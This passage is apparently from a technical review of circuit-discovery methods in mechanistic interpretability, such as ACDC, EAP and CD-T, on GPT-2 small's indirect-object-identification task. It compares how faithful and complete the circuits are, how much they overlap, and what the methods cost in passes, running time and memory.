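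Hanna and colleagues suspect that one of their own faithful circuits may have missed important heads that work against the answer. On a task in which the model names the category a word belongs to, EAP-IG with KL divergence reached full faithfulness at 2,000 edges, and neither of the circuits based on real patching did as well. They point out that many circuits can be faithful, but one that is both faithful and complete should be relatively unique. If hand-found circuits were complete, overlap with them would be a way to test completeness.

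The evidence on IOI gives little support for the assumption that a circuit with the right heads reproduces the behaviour. The hand-found circuit failed Wang and colleagues' hardest test of completeness, and its faithfulness depends heavily on how researchers measure it. Miller and colleagues warn that overlap with a reference circuit can mislead when the reference comes from a different ablation method. Overlap also weights every component equally, so an edge from the embeddings to the first MLP, which can decide whether a circuit works at all, counts as much as an edge to a backup name mover that barely affects the output.

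Hanna and colleagues also compared overlap with faithfulness across tasks by running the circuit for one task on another task's prompts. The share of nodes that two circuits had in common correlated strongly (0.86) with how well one did the other's task, but it predicted much less at moderate overlap. The circuits for naming a word's category and for naming a capital city's country had an overlap of 0.58. The category circuit recovered 61% of the behaviour on the capital-city task, but the capital-city circuit recovered only 20% on the category task, a difference that no symmetric measure of overlap can predict.

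To avoid doubts about the answer key, Mueller and colleagues trained a separate model to implement an IOI circuit they had specified in advance, and scored methods by their AUC over its edges. The two versions of EAP-IG scored 0.71 and 0.81, EAP scored 0.73 and UGS scored 0.74. Activation patching of every edge, which had the best CMD on GPT-2 small, scored only 0.28, below the 0.44 of random scores. Mueller and colleagues suggest this may be because they used fewer examples for this method, or because the effect of patching edges one at a time may not predict the effect of patching many together. These results come from a different model, so they can't show which of GPT-2 small's heads a method would miss.

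Hanna and colleagues suggest weighting each edge by its importance when measuring overlap, so that missing a crucial edge would lower the overlap more than missing a marginal one. This would require researchers to publish a score for every edge in their circuits. The reference key for IOI has no such scores, because Conmy and colleagues derived its 1,041 edges from a diagram of head classes.

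## What each method costs to run

ACDC may run GPT-2 small more than 30,000 times to find one IOI circuit, while EAP runs it three times. Subnetwork probing and CD-T fall in between. The gap is wider for a full ROC curve, because ACDC and subnetwork probing need a new run for each circuit size.

### Passes for one circuit

Counting forward and backward passes gives a rough comparison that doesn't depend on hardware. The counts below are for GPT-2 small with each head's input split into query, key and value.

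| Method | Passes for one circuit | Extra work for another circuit size |
|---|---|---|
| ACDC | Up to 32,923 forward, plus 2 to set up | A new search |
| Subnetwork probing | 1 forward and 1 backward per training step | A new training run |
| CD-T | About 1 forward per candidate head in each round | New later rounds |
| EAP-IG with 5 steps | 6 forward, 5 backward | None |
| EAP | 2 forward, 1 backward | None |
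| Head importance | 2 forward, 1 backward | None |

ACDC runs the model once on the clean prompts and once on the corrupted prompts, then once more for each edge it tests. The total can be lower than 32,923, the number of edges in the graph, because a program can delete the edges into a disconnected head without testing them. With a higher threshold, ACDC removes more heads and has fewer edges to test.

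ACDC has to run its tests in order because each one starts from the circuit that earlier deletions left. Activation patching of every edge takes about as many passes, but its tests are independent, so a researcher can divide them among several GPUs.

EAP-IG takes a forward and a backward pass for each interpolation step, plus one forward pass on the corrupted prompts. The last step uses the clean prompts, so the clean activations need no separate pass. Five steps take 11 passes, compared with three for EAP. Hanna and colleagues describe EAP-IG as m times slower than EAP in theory, where m is the number of steps.

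The compute needed for subnetwork probing depends on the number of training steps. If a backward pass takes about twice as much compute as a forward pass, a common rule of thumb, 11,000 steps take about as much compute as a full ACDC search. IBCircuit, which also trains masks, is a rough guide to a realistic number of steps. The version by Seth and colleagues trains for 1,000 epochs by default with all the prompts in one batch, so it takes 1,000 steps. Subnetwork probing of that length would take about one-eleventh as much compute as a full ACDC search.

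Hsu and colleagues estimate that each CD-T decomposition takes about as much arithmetic as one forward pass. It often takes less, because the program can reuse activations from before the source head and stop once it reaches the targets. The first round tests all 144 heads, and the second tests at most the 132 heads below layer 11. The two rounds therefore take up to 276 decompositions, which is roughly 100 times as many passes as EAP takes and 100 times fewer than ACDC takes. Pruning adds one run of the circuit for each head it tests for removal.

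Splitting heads by token position, as Wang and colleagues did by hand, multiplies these numbers. The example sentence has 14 tokens, so CD-T's first round would grow from 144 decompositions to 2,016, and ACDC would have roughly 460,000 edges to test. Hsu and colleagues call ACDC's runtime at this scale impractical. Conmy and colleagues did not split by position in their docstring experiments because it would have made the search much slower on such long prompts.

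### Does ACDC's cost grow exponentially?

The number of forward passes ACDC needs grows roughly with the square of the number of nodes, because ACDC tests each edge once and a graph with n nodes has at most n(n − 1)/2 pairs of nodes to connect. Syed and colleagues incorrectly describe this growth as exponential.

GPT-2 small has 158 nodes, counting the token embeddings and the output as one node each, which gives 12,403 pairs. Heads in the same layer have no edges between them, which rules out 792 pairs and leaves 11,611 edges. Splitting each head's input into query, key and value raises the count to 32,491.

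A model with 24 layers of the same width would have 134,245 edges, about four times as many as GPT-2 small. If the number of passes grew exponentially with the number of nodes, doubling the nodes would square the passes, to about a billion. The number of possible circuits grows exponentially, because each edge can be in or out, but ACDC doesn't try them all.

The total computation grows faster than the number of passes because each pass through the 24-layer model would take about twice as long. A full search would therefore take about eight times as much computation, while EAP would still need only three passes. Syed and colleagues are right that EAP scales much better, but they overstate how quickly ACDC's computation grows.

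### One circuit or a whole ROC curve

Once EAP has scored the edges, plotting the ROC curve takes no further model runs, because it only involves comparing lists of edges with the reference circuit. The same is true of head importance once it has scored its 444 components.

A curve with 20 thresholds could take up to 658,460 tests with ACDC, while EAP needs three passes. Subnetwork probing would take about as much compute as three full ACDC searches, using the 32 penalties that Conmy and colleagues used on the induction task and 1,000 steps per run. The later version that masks edges needs only one training run.

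Measuring a faithfulness curve adds compute for every method, because the researcher has to run each circuit. Hanna and colleagues tested circuits of 17 sizes, from 30 to 1,000 edges, for each method and task. For EAP, measuring the circuits therefore took more passes than finding them.

### Measured running times

Three groups report running times for IOI on GPT-2 small.

| Source | Method | Time | Settings |
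|---|---|---|---|
| Conmy and colleagues | ACDC | 8 minutes | NVIDIA A100, 50 prompts, no query, key and value split, nine-head circuit |
| Conmy and colleagues | ACDC | Sometimes several hours | Circuits that kept more than 10% of the edges |
| Hsu and colleagues | CD-T | Seconds | NVIDIA A100, 25 prompts, whole heads |
| Hsu and colleagues | EAP | Similar to CD-T | Same GPU, node level |
| Hsu and colleagues | ACDC | Often hours | Same GPU, node level |
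| Seth and colleagues | CD-T | 25 s | 256 prompts for discovery and 256 for evaluation; times include both |
| Seth and colleagues | IBCircuit | 63 s | Same |
| Seth and colleagues | EAP | 66 s | Same |
| Seth and colleagues | EAP-IG | 87 s | Same |
| Seth and colleagues | EAP-GP | 140 s | Same |
| Seth and colleagues | ACDC | 3,322 s (55 minutes) | Same |

All three groups found ACDC slow, but its running time varies widely with the settings. The 8-minute run used a high threshold and the smaller graph of 11,611 edges. If ACDC tested every edge, each test took about 0.04 seconds. The runs that took hours kept far more of the model. They supply most of the points on the frontiers of the ROC curves, so they account for much of the computing time needed to calculate ACDC's AUC.

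Hsu and colleagues report that ACDC takes hours on the same kind of GPU. They averaged the running time over all the thresholds in their sweep, so slow runs at low thresholds may have raised the average. They plot the times on a logarithmic scale but don't give exact figures. Their claim that CD-T reduces the running time "from hours to seconds" is true compared with ACDC, but EAP was about as fast as CD-T in the same test.

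EAP and CD-T took similar times even though CD-T needs about 100 times as many passes. One pass of GPT-2 small over 25 short prompts takes a tiny fraction of a second on an A100, so fixed overhead, such as loading data, can hide a large difference in the number of passes. The difference should be easier to see on a larger model.

The times from Seth and colleagues also show that the number of passes is a poor guide to running time on a small model. EAP-IG took only 1.3 times as long as EAP, although its five steps should require five times as much gradient computation. Evaluation time doesn't explain why the difference is so small. CD-T finished discovery and evaluation in 25 seconds, so if evaluation takes about the same time for every method, EAP spent at least 41 of its 66 seconds on discovery. EAP-IG's discovery would then have taken at most 1.5 times as long as EAP's.

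The same paper gives separate discovery times for a larger model, Llama-3.2-1B, on IOI. EAP took 82 seconds and EAP-IG took 140 seconds to score whole heads and MLPs, a ratio of 1.7. They took 77 and 147 seconds to score individual neurons, a ratio of 1.9. Integrated gradients therefore less than doubled the running time in practice, at least in this library.

### Why times from different papers can't be ranked

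The computation in each pass grows with the number of prompts, and the three groups used 25, 50 and 256 prompts to find circuits. ACDC took 8 minutes in 2023 and 55 minutes in 2026, about seven times as long. The later run used about five times as many prompts, which alone could account for most of the difference.

The reported times also cover different work. Seth and colleagues include two evaluations of the finished circuit, while Hsu and colleagues time only the algorithm. The 8-minute ACDC run also used a graph with about a third as many edges as the split graph that Conmy and colleagues used for their ROC curves.

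CircuitKIT's version of CD-T uses a different calculation from the original, so its 25-second run time doesn't show how long the original search would take on 256 prompts.

Comparisons within one paper are safer because the software and prompts are the same. The safest conclusion is that ACDC is much slower than the gradient methods. In the 2026 run, it took 50 times as long as EAP, and the ratio would have been larger if the times had excluded evaluation. The order of the fast methods is less certain, because the three-second gap between IBCircuit and EAP could easily change with different hardware or a different number of training epochs.

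### Memory

Hsu and colleagues estimate that one CD-T decomposition uses less than three times the memory of a forward pass. The extra memory holds the relevant and irrelevant parts of each activation separately. Total memory and computation grow in proportion to the number of prompts.

Memory limited IBCircuit in the comparison by Seth and colleagues. The method trains on all the prompts in a single batch, so the activations it must store grow with the size of the model. Seth and colleagues give this as their reason for comparing the six methods on GPT-2 small rather than a larger model.

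ACDC and EAP both store the corrupted outputs of the 157 nodes where the model's edges start. At four bytes per number, these take about 7 MB for a 14-token prompt, or 340 MB for 50 such prompts. Running time is a much bigger obstacle for ACDC than memory on a model of this size.

### Running ACDC on the edges that EAP keeps

Syed and colleagues recommend running EAP before ACDC, which would also greatly reduce the compute ACDC needs. If EAP kept 1,000 edges of the IOI graph, ACDC would test at most 1,000 edges, about 33 times fewer than in a full search. EAP's three passes would add almost no compute.

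In the docstring test, where the combination did better than EAP alone, they varied the cut-off for EAP and the threshold for ACDC independently. They compared the settings using Youden's J, the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. A circuit that finds 90% of the reference edges and wrongly includes 10% of the others has a J of 0.8. They show these results only in plots.

The docstring result for running ACDC after EAP is limited evidence for IOI, where Syed and colleagues didn't test the combination. The docstring model's graph has only 1,377 edges, so a full ACDC search already took little compute and the combination couldn't save much time. ACDC had also beaten EAP on docstring completion, so adding it as a second stage was more likely to improve the circuit there than on IOI.

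Running EAP before ACDC means choosing an EAP cut-off as well as an ACDC threshold. A stricter cut-off saves time by leaving ACDC fewer edges to test, but it risks losing more of the circuit. Trying ten cut-offs with ten thresholds takes 100 ACDC searches, although EAP has to score the edges only once.

The metric for the second stage also matters on IOI, because EAP would probably keep the negative name movers, while an ACDC search that used the logit difference would probably remove them.
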